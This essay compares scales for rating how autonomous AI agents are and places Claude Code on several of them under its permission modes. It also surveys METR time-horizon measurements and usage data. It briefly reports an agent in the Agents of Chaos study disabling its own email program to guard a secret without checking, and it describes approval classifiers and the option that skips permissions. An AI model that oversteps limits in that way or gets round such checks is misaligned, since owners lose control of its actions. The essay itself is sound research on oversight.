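Other researchers make an exception for such cases. Feng and colleagues think careful development of level 5 agents may be justified in a closed environment, or where a user's interference would make the result worse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are contained, its capabilities are limited and it reliably does what people want.

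Mitchell and colleagues also describe an early forerunner of artificial agents, a water clock that Ktesibios of Alexandria built in about 250 BC. Its regulator kept the flow of water constant, some two thousand years before Watt's governor. Their scale cannot rate the clock because it grades only what a machine-learned model controls.

### Knowing when to hand over

Asking for help lowers an agent's level in Feng and colleagues' scheme, but it can also be a sign of good judgement. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, made that judgement a step on a scale from L0 to L5, adapted from the levels for cars:

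- At L0, a factory robot repeats fixed motions even if the part is missing.
- At L1, a grammar checker suggests corrections that the writer can accept.
- At L2, a robot vacuum cleaner does a room alone but needs a person's help with a new obstacle.
- At L3, a surgical robot stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if it detects unexpected bleeding.
- At L4, a warehouse robot works continuously inside a fence, and supervisors can override it.
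- At L5, a digital farm manager decides what to plant, water and harvest with no human oversight.

The vacuum cleaner and the surgical robot both work alone for a while and then need a person. The surgical robot is a level higher because it decides when to return control. Mirsky graded autonomy this way partly to argue that good AI teammates should sometimes refuse an order, as a guide dog refuses to lead its owner into traffic. A machine can refuse orders well only if it can judge its situation.

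*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to six AI agents. The agents had email accounts, a chat service and control of their own computers, and 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One agent, trying to protect a secret, had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. *Agents of Chaos* placed the agents at L2. The agents could send emails and manage files by themselves, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners.

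The agents did ask for help, but not at the right moments, which kept them below L3. The software woke them every 30 minutes so that they could continue working unprompted, but they rarely did so and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Faults in the software may have contributed to this. The result is a useful illustration of the scale but not an independent test of it, because Mirsky co-wrote the study.

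The researchers also disagree about the highest level of autonomy. Morris and colleagues expect a fully autonomous AI to know when to consult people. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, a level 5 agent has no way to consult its user, who has only a log and an off-switch. An AI that worked alone for a month and then asked its owner a sensible question could be level 5 on the first scale but not on the second.

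This partly explains why experts can disagree about whether fully autonomous agents exist. Lassiter and Bent wrote in September 2026 that none were yet in operation. But Feng and colleagues had already listed two level 5 examples in June 2025: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which runs research projects. Their level 5 requires only that the user has no part in the work, however narrow the work is.

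### Capability and permission in an oil company

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ExxonMobil developed for its own AI agents. Each agent gets two ratings, one for what it can do and one for what the company allows it to do. The paper compares agents to employees, who may be able to do a job but still need a manager's approval.

| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
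|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives results when called | Does a small task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise people | Gives advice, and people do the rest |
| 3 | Completes tasks that people define | Acts under supervision, with approval or a way to undo or limit mistakes |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Works towards a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving each step |
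| 5 | Runs a whole operation and adapts as it goes | Makes and carries out decisions within policies that people set in advance |

Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which sets the highest permission it can have, so a C4 agent can have at most A4. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, considering how much damage a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower permission, and if even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

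Zheng and colleagues describe a system that finds gaps in data from drilling sensors, works out the cause and starts a job to fill them. Its ability is C4, but the company runs it at autonomy level A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. A second system, with C3 ability, helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It may only give advice, at A2, because a bad decision about equipment deep in a well is largely irreversible.

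The first system's rating also depends on where the reviewers draw its boundary. The system consists of several smaller agents, each of which is C3. Together they can pursue the goal of finding and fixing gaps, so the whole system is C4. Reviewers who rated each agent separately would underestimate the system.

This scheme distinguishes ability from authority more clearly than the others do. Bradshaw and colleagues had called these self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Zheng and colleagues say that Feng and colleagues describe the user's roles clearly, but object that their scheme gives no procedure for assessing capability or weighing the consequences of choosing a level.

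The company's own scheme also has weaknesses. An A1 agent carries out small tasks, while an A2 agent only gives advice, so the higher permission involves less action. The rule that capability limits permission is a sensible precaution for a company's AI projects, but it does not hold for machines in general. A thermostat would be C1 at best and so could have no more than A1, which means acting only when a person calls it, yet thermostats run safely without being called. Zheng and colleagues have not yet studied whether different reviewers would give the same system the same level.

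### Choosing a scale

Lassiter and Bent sort measures of autonomy by whether they grade the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. They also describe four levels from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. At the lowest level, the system only makes recommendations. At the second it acts if a person approves, at the third it acts unless a person stops it, and at the highest it acts with no human involvement. The OECD separates approval from veto, as the ten-level list and the Pentagon's directive do.

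The scales answer different questions, so the right one depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Scale | What it measures | How to find the level | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, performance and generality | How well a system performs compared with skilled adults, and on how many kinds of task | Test it on many tasks and take the level it reaches on most | To compare the abilities of AI systems or follow progress over time |
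| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | The AI's role, from tool to agent | Describe how people and the AI share the work | To explain to a general audience how people use a system |
| OpenAI's five stages | The kind of work AI can do | Match the system to a short description | To understand the company's statements about its plans |
| Feng and colleagues | What the user still has to do | Examine the design, or find the least help with which the agent succeeds | To design an agent or decide how its user should supervise it |
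| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality | Judge each separately from descriptions | To compare very different machines, such as a chatbot and a car |
| Mitchell and colleagues | How far the model controls the program | Read the code | To check a program's structure before anyone runs it |
| Mirsky | How independently an agent works, including whether it knows when to hand over | Watch what it does when a task goes beyond its abilities | To decide whether a person can safely leave it alone |
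| Zheng and colleagues | Capability and permission, separately | Rate the capability, then lower the permission until the risk is acceptable | To approve an agent for use in an organisation |
| OECD | Who has the final say over an action | Ask what happens if the person does nothing | To describe one action quickly, or write a rule about approval |

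## Placing one coding agent on several scales

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A user describes a job in ordinary language, and the model reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands. The user chooses how much of this needs approval, so people run the same product in very different ways.

The ratings below are the author's own, and neither Anthropic nor the researchers who designed the scales have endorsed them. They are based on Anthropic's documentation from the second half of 2026, which describes how the company intended the product to behave, not on tests of the product.

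### Three ways to run the same job

Suppose one of a project's tests (small programs that check the code) has started to fail, and somebody wants Claude Code to fix the fault.

In Manual mode, the user must approve every action except reading, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Claude Code opens the relevant files by itself, then asks before it runs the test, before it changes a line and before it runs the test again. It can't continue the repair until the user responds to each request.

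The user can instead switch approval off with an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions". Edits and commands then run immediately, with a few exceptions. For example, if the model tries to delete the user's home folder, Claude Code still prompts the user and refuses the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes. Anthropic tells users to use this mode only in isolated environments, such as a virtual machine without internet access, where a mistake cannot damage the main computer.

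In the third set-up, Claude Code runs on a schedule. The user writes the instruction once, for instance to run the tests every weeknight and repair whatever fails. The work happens on Anthropic's computers, so the user's laptop can be closed. These runs normally start in what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, the run stops until somebody answers a prompt. Unless the user instructs otherwise, Claude Code puts its repairs on a separate branch, a parallel version of the code that a person can review before adopting it.

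### The ratings

Each cell gives a rating and the fact that determines it. A question mark means the rating is doubtful. The rating on the ten-level scale covers a single decision, choosing and running a command.

| Scale | User approves each action | Approval switched off | Scheduled in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels from 1978 | 5: it runs the command if the user agrees | 7?: it runs the command at once and shows it on the screen | 8?: the user has to open the record of the run to see the command |
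| Morris and colleagues, role | 3, collaborator?: the model proposes each step and the user accepts or refuses it | 4, expert?: the model leads and the user can guide it | 5, agent?: it works with nobody present |
| Feng and colleagues, user's role | 2, collaborator?: the model plans, but the user has a say in every step | 4, approver?: it rarely stops for the user | 4, approver: it stops mainly when the classifier keeps blocking it |
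| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | 2: the user has to stay and answer | 4?: it can do the whole job alone in a suitable environment | 4: it does the whole job alone unless a check fails |
| Efficacy | 3?: it changes files, with permission | 3?: it changes files directly | 3?: it changes files and can post messages |
| Goal complexity | 4: it splits the repair into steps and puts them in order | 4: the model is the same | 4: the model is the same |
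| Generality | 3?: it can do several kinds of work by writing code | 3?: the model is the same | 3?: the model is the same |

In Manual mode, the agent is closer to level 2 than to level 1 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because level 1 would leave the planning to the user and here the model plans the repair. This rating is the easiest to get wrong, because the user approves nearly everything and level 4 is named "approver". But a level 4 agent seeks approval only when it meets an obstacle or is about to do something consequential. Feng and colleagues write that an agent that has to consult its user before each action has a low level of autonomy, however capable it is.

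With approval switched off, "approver" is now the best fit for the user's role, even though the user approves almost nothing. Level 5 doesn't fit because it would give the user no way to intervene, and a Claude Code user can still send it messages. The model can also still ask the user questions, because switching approval off doesn't answer them automatically. If it often asked for advice, level 3 would fit better.

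Every match to a role from Morris and colleagues is doubtful, because the roles depend on who leads and the documentation mostly covers who approves. A user who plans every detail of the repair and has Claude Code type it is using it more as a consultant than as a collaborator, even though the setting is the same.

The efficacy rating is doubtful for a different reason. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide environments into simulated, mediated and physical, and direct action on a computer fits none of these well. Deleting a file, for example, needs no human go-between, moves no physical object and may be impossible to undo. The table's scores of 3 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality follow Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, with software tools. A newer model may deserve a 4 for generality.

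### What changes with the setting

The first two columns differ in only one setting. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so the user can change them without altering the model. Even so, the rating rises from 5 to 7 on the ten-level list, from 3 to 4 on Morris and colleagues' scale, and from 2 to 4 on both Feng and colleagues' scale and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of autonomy. The ratings for goal complexity and generality do not change.

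Claude Code is a real example of what Feng and colleagues illustrated with an imaginary agent, except that its developers let the user make much of the decision about autonomy. In a terminal, a user who started with the option available can turn off approval mid-job by repeatedly pressing a two-key shortcut until the no-approval mode appears.

Changing Claude Code's settings changes its ratings only on the scales where old machines already did well. In Manual mode, it acts alone less than a thermostat does, but it scores higher than a thermostat for goal complexity and generality in every set-up. Someone who calls Claude Code an agent because it acts by itself is therefore describing only some of its settings. The variety and complexity of what it can do are better grounds for calling it new.

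Efficacy might fall when autonomy rises. If the user follows Anthropic's advice and switches approval off only inside an isolated machine, the agent works in something close to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's simulated environment, with firm boundaries and a state the user can reset. Intermediate impact there would rate a 2 for efficacy. An agent with more freedom can therefore have less power to do damage, and a single number for "agency" would not show this.

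### Where the scales disagree

The ten-level list puts the scheduled run above the one with approval switched off, although the scheduled run faces more checks. In the scheduled run, the classifier by default blocks commands that send sensitive data outside the project or release software to customers, while the other set-up usually lets them through. The scheduled run gets the higher number only because its user learns less about what it does. If the instruction also told Claude Code to post a summary of every action to the team's chat, the rating would drop to 7. A manager worried about damage would probably rank the two set-ups the other way round.

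Both set-ups score a 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, even though the user is at the keyboard in one and asleep in the other. The scale also leaves out the classifier, which doesn't count as a user because it made no request. The ten-level list counts the classifier as part of the computer, so neither scale can distinguish an agent that another machine checks from an unchecked one.

A schedule doesn't determine an agent's level of autonomy either. Claude Code can also run scheduled tasks on the user's own computer, each with its own permission mode, and Anthropic warns that such a run can stall until the user answers a prompt. A task in Manual mode could start at nine every morning, read a few files and then wait for the user to approve its first command. That command is still at level 5 of the ten-level list, even though the task started without being asked.

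### Placements in published work

Feng and colleagues classified OpenAI's Operator, which used a web browser on its user's behalf, as level 2 in a footnote that gives no reason. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agents on the market, put browser agents at levels 4 to 5 of the same scale because users had little chance to intervene once the agent had started.

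By the end of 2025, OpenAI had closed Operator and moved its functions into ChatGPT Agent. Staufer and colleagues treated ChatGPT Agent as a chat product and rated it at levels 2 to 4. It asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying. They rated Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity, at levels 4 to 5 because it takes such steps without asking for approval once a user has started it.

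The way raters read the scale probably changed too. An agent that browses alone and asks before it pays fits the description of level 4 quite well. Level 2 would suit Operator if the rating depended on whether the user could take over at any moment. Staufer and colleagues also gave most products a range of levels, whereas Operator got a single level. Unfamiliarity with the scale probably doesn't explain the difference, since Kevin Feng worked on both papers. Nobody rated the same product twice, so the two ratings are poor evidence that browser agents rose by two or three levels in a year.

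The Index has a clearer problem in its entry requirements. An agent had to have at least "intermediate autonomy", which is level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. Staufer and colleagues say this corresponds to level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, but the system does most of the work alone at Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3 and shares it with the user at Feng and colleagues' level 2. Feng and colleagues' level 3 would be a closer match.

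This could decide whether a product qualifies. In Manual mode, Claude Code scores 2 on both scales in the table above, so it would meet one version of the requirement and fail the other. The Index includes Claude Code, which is reasonable given its other modes, but a product with only an equivalent of Manual mode would be a borderline case.

*Agents of Chaos* shows that a defensible placement can still mislead. Its six agents could run any command on their own computers, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. They also answered routine emails without approval, which is level 7 or higher on the ten-level list. But Shapira and colleagues placed them at level 2 of Mirsky's scale, where the level also depends on whether an agent knows when to hand over to a person.

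A low level on Mirsky's scale does not mean that an agent is closely supervised or safe. An agent with free use of a computer is more dangerous if it judges poorly when to stop. Claude Code's scheduled runs stop after three blocked actions, but that alone would not place them at level 3, because a counter triggers the stop and the model may not have noticed that anything was wrong.

### Rules for a sound placement

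Anyone who assigns a level to an AI agent can avoid most of these errors by stating four things:

1. **The scale.** "Level 2" means shared work to Feng and colleagues and poor judgement about handing over to Mirsky. Names are no safer than numbers, since a "collaborator" is level 3 for Morris and colleagues and level 2 for Feng and colleagues. The rating should rest on the definition.
2. **The set-up.** This includes the permission mode, the software tools, the environment and the date. In July 2026, Anthropic described scheduled runs as having "no approval prompts", which would have put them closer to Feng and colleagues' level 5. By November, a run could stop and wait for its user. Anthropic has also replaced Manual mode with auto mode as the usual starting point, so "Claude Code with its standard settings" no longer means what it did.
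3. **The task, and the decision within it.** With approval switched off, Claude Code is at about level 7 of the ten-level list when it runs a test, but at level 5 when it tries to delete the home folder. The countdown before that deletion looks like level 6, where the machine acts unless somebody objects, but here the machine does nothing unless somebody agrees.
4. **Typical or greatest autonomy.** The greatest autonomy that Claude Code offers depends on its most permissive settings. Its typical autonomy depends on which settings people choose and how often they step in, and the documentation cannot answer that.

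A complete placement might read, "In November 2026, with approval switched off, Claude Code typically ran a project's tests at level 7 of the ten-level list." Another person could check that sentence and say which part they disputed.

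## Measuring where present AI systems sit

To study how much AI systems can do alone and how much freedom people give them, researchers set the systems tasks and count the successes, compare the controls developers build into their products, and study records of how people use agents at work. These methods measure different things, so the same system can look nearly independent by one method and closely supervised by another.

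### How METR finds a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known capability test in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The test measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes.

METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

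1. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt each task while METR times them. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes.
2. The AI agent attempts each task six times with software tools and no human help, and a program scores the results. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
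4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve is logistic. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give its formula, where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the length of the task:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

The fraction on the left is the odds of success. A higher *a* means a more able agent, and *b* sets how fast the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *t* is in minutes, *a* is 4.79 and *b* is 0.69. The odds then halve with each doubling:

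| Length of task for a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Anyone planning to let it work unsupervised would care more about the 80% horizon.

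A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for the period an agent can work alone. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take an agent well under an hour. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

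The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a definite measure of success. The people METR timed were new to the projects. An employee who knew the code would often be faster, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to two hours of a new contractor's work.

METR doesn't add up the lengths of separate short tasks. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. By the same reasoning, a thermostat that runs all winter would have a time horizon of a few seconds, the time a person needs to read a thermometer and flip a switch. The thermostat has plenty of autonomy, but it never has to carry a plan through many steps. Time horizons therefore measure an ability that old automatic machines almost entirely lacked.

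### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, an early language model from 2019, could complete only tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Later models could complete much longer tasks. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, expected models to handle tasks of up to about 24 hours by the end of the year. A new model reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the January forecasts already looked much too cautious by March.

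METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to The Information, as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Source |
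|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | About 2 seconds | Understanding AI |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Cotra |
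| Claude Mythos, early version | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | Late 2026 | About a working week | Faisal |

The estimates from 2026 are much less certain than the earlier ones. For Claude Mythos, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only 5 of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but the figures for how long humans take on the new set are mostly estimates, so "a working week" is a rough figure.

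Time horizons have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up, with no single jump that stands out. They doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggests the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the latest models. METR also found exponential trends outside software, though horizons differed greatly between fields.

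A moderate jump could still go undetected in the recent data. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so one model could be twice as capable as the trend predicts and no one could tell.

A related dispute concerns progress inside Anthropic. METR had privileged access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding as capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This comparison uses an index that combines many tests, not time horizons. A forum user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and saw a substantial jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. METR had argued against a jump alone,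 but the data fit a jump and a steeper slope together quite well. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### How far to trust the horizons

The human timings are one weak point. Typically about four people attempted each task, and for 29% of the 228 tasks METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate, as Nguyen and Fithian note. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the results to allow for errors in the timings. If all the timings were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3, so a reported 16 hours could be anything from 7 to 37. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every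 horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow.

If METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, which would affect the growth rate. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

The choice of curve also matters. METR assumes that a task gets harder for an AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, which predicted results on held-out tasks better. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. An advance from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Some of the rapid progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably came from crossing this easier range. That can't explain the growth since then, which has all been above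 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth is exponential.

Another criticism is that companies train their models on exactly these kinds of work. *How to game the METR plot* notes that one range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, many of them cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, and that one or two extra successes there noticeably lengthened the horizon. The criticism is that companies concentrate on the skills the chart measures, not that they set out to improve their results on it. This is a good reason not to apply the horizons to law or nursing, but a weaker objection to the claim that AI systems have become much better at software.

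METR also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. In March, it corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated some recent horizons, lowering them by up to 20%. Both changes are small compared with the growth in horizons from seconds to days. The trend is much more certain than any single horizon estimate, and it is enough to judge whether AI systems can now carry out long tasks.

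### Work that a program cannot score

METR's original tasks all had answers that a program could check. In the November update, METR added some that need judgement. It asked models to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and staff scored the designs. Faisal reports that none was good enough to use. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

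OpenAI's figures for agents doing its own work show a similar difference. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help and do well at monitoring training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve running trained models. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours on OpenAI's everyday work, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

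In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that can complete some tasks of that length can still fail at many that take an afternoon. OpenAI adds that the intern works under human direction and that people still set its research priorities.

The writer and investor Naam (2026) pressed this criticism furthest in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using the companies' data, Naam estimated the 80% horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. These ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on another index. Employees may also assign some impossible tasks, which a designed test can exclude.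 Even so, these problems alone are unlikely to explain such large ratios, and METR itself says that real jobs are messier than its tasks and that agents do worse on messy work.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and staff graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

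The models tended to settle for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. Mirsky's scale grades an agent's ability to recognise when it should hand over to a person, and an agent that overrates its own work will often fail to do so.

Yet in the same autumn AI agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI published the solution on 8 September 2026. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the flow can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force.

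The run used up to 880,000 hours of agent time, but nobody can convert that into a time horizon, because METR's measure depends on how long the task would take one person. It is also uncertain how much of the work was the agents' own idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Automatic checking helps reconcile the Navier–Stokes proof with Epoch's results. A computer can recognise a correct proof, so it matters little if thousands of agents fail as long as one succeeds. But nobody has an automatic test for a good research report, so a person has to read every attempt. AI systems can therefore work alone for much longer when a machine can check the result, and automatic checking may help more than a more capable model would.

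### What 30 products allow

A capability test doesn't reveal how much freedom a product has once people buy it. Staufer and colleagues looked at this for the 2025 AI Agent Index. They began with 95 candidates and kept 30, using a test in three parts:

- **Agency.** The product had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool uses in a row, change things outside the conversation and cope with vague instructions. It needed all four.
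- **Impact.** It had to attract at least 10,000 web searches or 20,000 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code, or come from a company worth at least $1 billion or on a list of leading developers.
- **Practicality.** It had to be on public release, work without programming skills and handle many kinds of task.

Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each product, including its approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops. They relied on public documents and demonstrations and did not run experiments. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, mostly those about safety and how agents deal with other people's websites. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies offered substantive comments.

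The levels below are on Feng and colleagues' scale, which runs from 1, where the user does the planning, to 5, where the user only watches.

| Kind of product | Number | Usual level | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with software tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | They generally stop after each turn and wait for the user |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | They carry on through many pages, with little chance for the user to step in |
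| Enterprise workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 in operation | A person lays out the steps, and later events start the agent |

The enterprise agents show why a single number can mislead. Suppose an office manager builds an agent to process invoices, choosing each step on the screen. The manager is in charge while building it. After that, the agent starts whenever an invoice arrives, and it may check and file the invoice before anyone in the office has seen it. The manager has handed over the work but made many of the decisions in advance, much like the engineers who wrote the Harpy's targeting criteria.

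These levels cannot show how autonomous AI products are in general, because the Index included only products with a fair amount of autonomy. The researchers also rated the most capable version that a customer could readily set up, so the levels are closer to the greatest autonomy on offer than to the typical amount. The Index stops at the end of 2025. It is good evidence that products at level 4 and above were on ordinary sale by then, but it gives little indication of how many people used them at those levels.

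### How people use a coding agent

Anthropic can answer part of that question from its records of Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) measured "turns". A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell slightly, perhaps because the number of users doubled or because people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

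The longest turns grew longer gradually, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the increase came partly from growing trust, more ambitious projects and a better product, and that the models could already have handled more freedom than they were given. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. New models spread gradually, and a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn, which could hide an improvement.

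Users supervised the agent differently as they gained experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with approval switched off | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

These figures are consistent, because a user who approves every step has little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and stop it when something goes wrong. On the ten-level list from 1978, experienced users move from level 5, where the machine waits for approval, towards levels 6 and 7, where it acts unless or until somebody objects. The shift is gradual across users, although each user makes it in a single step by changing a setting.

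The agent also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of these stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, the weakness Shapira and colleagues found in their six agents.

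Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by agents that other companies had built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 67% of calls for complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest work. Nearly half of all the calls were in software engineering.

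The 73% is an upper bound. Claude classified the actions, and staff who checked its answers found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none but almost never missed real involvement. So at least 27% of the actions probably had nobody directly involved. Even 0.8% of this sample is about 8,000 actions, any of which could matter a great deal to the person who receives the email or loses the money.

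Other limits could bias the results in either direction. A person may have reviewed some of the "uninvolved" actions later, outside Anthropic's view. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests, not real attacks. Long coding jobs contribute many calls each, so they count for more than short jobs. The data also cover only one company's models, in a field where people can test the result before relying on it. A lawyer can't run a contract to see whether it works, so trust may grow more slowly in law.

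### Later in 2026

Coding agents have since become a bigger part of their users' work. Anthropic later studied about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people, up to April 2026, and put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. The earlier approval rates are also out of date, because they were measured before auto mode became the usual starting point.

Personal agents brought similar freedom to people who don't write code. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reported that they can browse, send email and buy things through the user's accounts without waiting for a request. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta's competing agent, Muse, had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta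 puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

These numbers count sign-ups and don't measure how much users let the agents do. A user might let an agent book restaurants and never give it a bank card. But emails and purchases are hard to take back, so if personal agents send many emails or make many purchases, the share of irreversible actions is likely to rise above the level Anthropic found in mostly software work.

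The models behind such agents still make many mistakes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer through its screen, taking about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. That is fast progress, but an agent that gets more than a quarter of its tasks wrong would still need supervision.

### A range for each class of system

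The table shows where the main classes of AI system were on Feng and colleagues' scale as of December 2026. It omits robotaxis because they have their own scale, on which they are at level 4.

| Class of system | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 1 to 3, occasionally 4 | The AI Agent Index |
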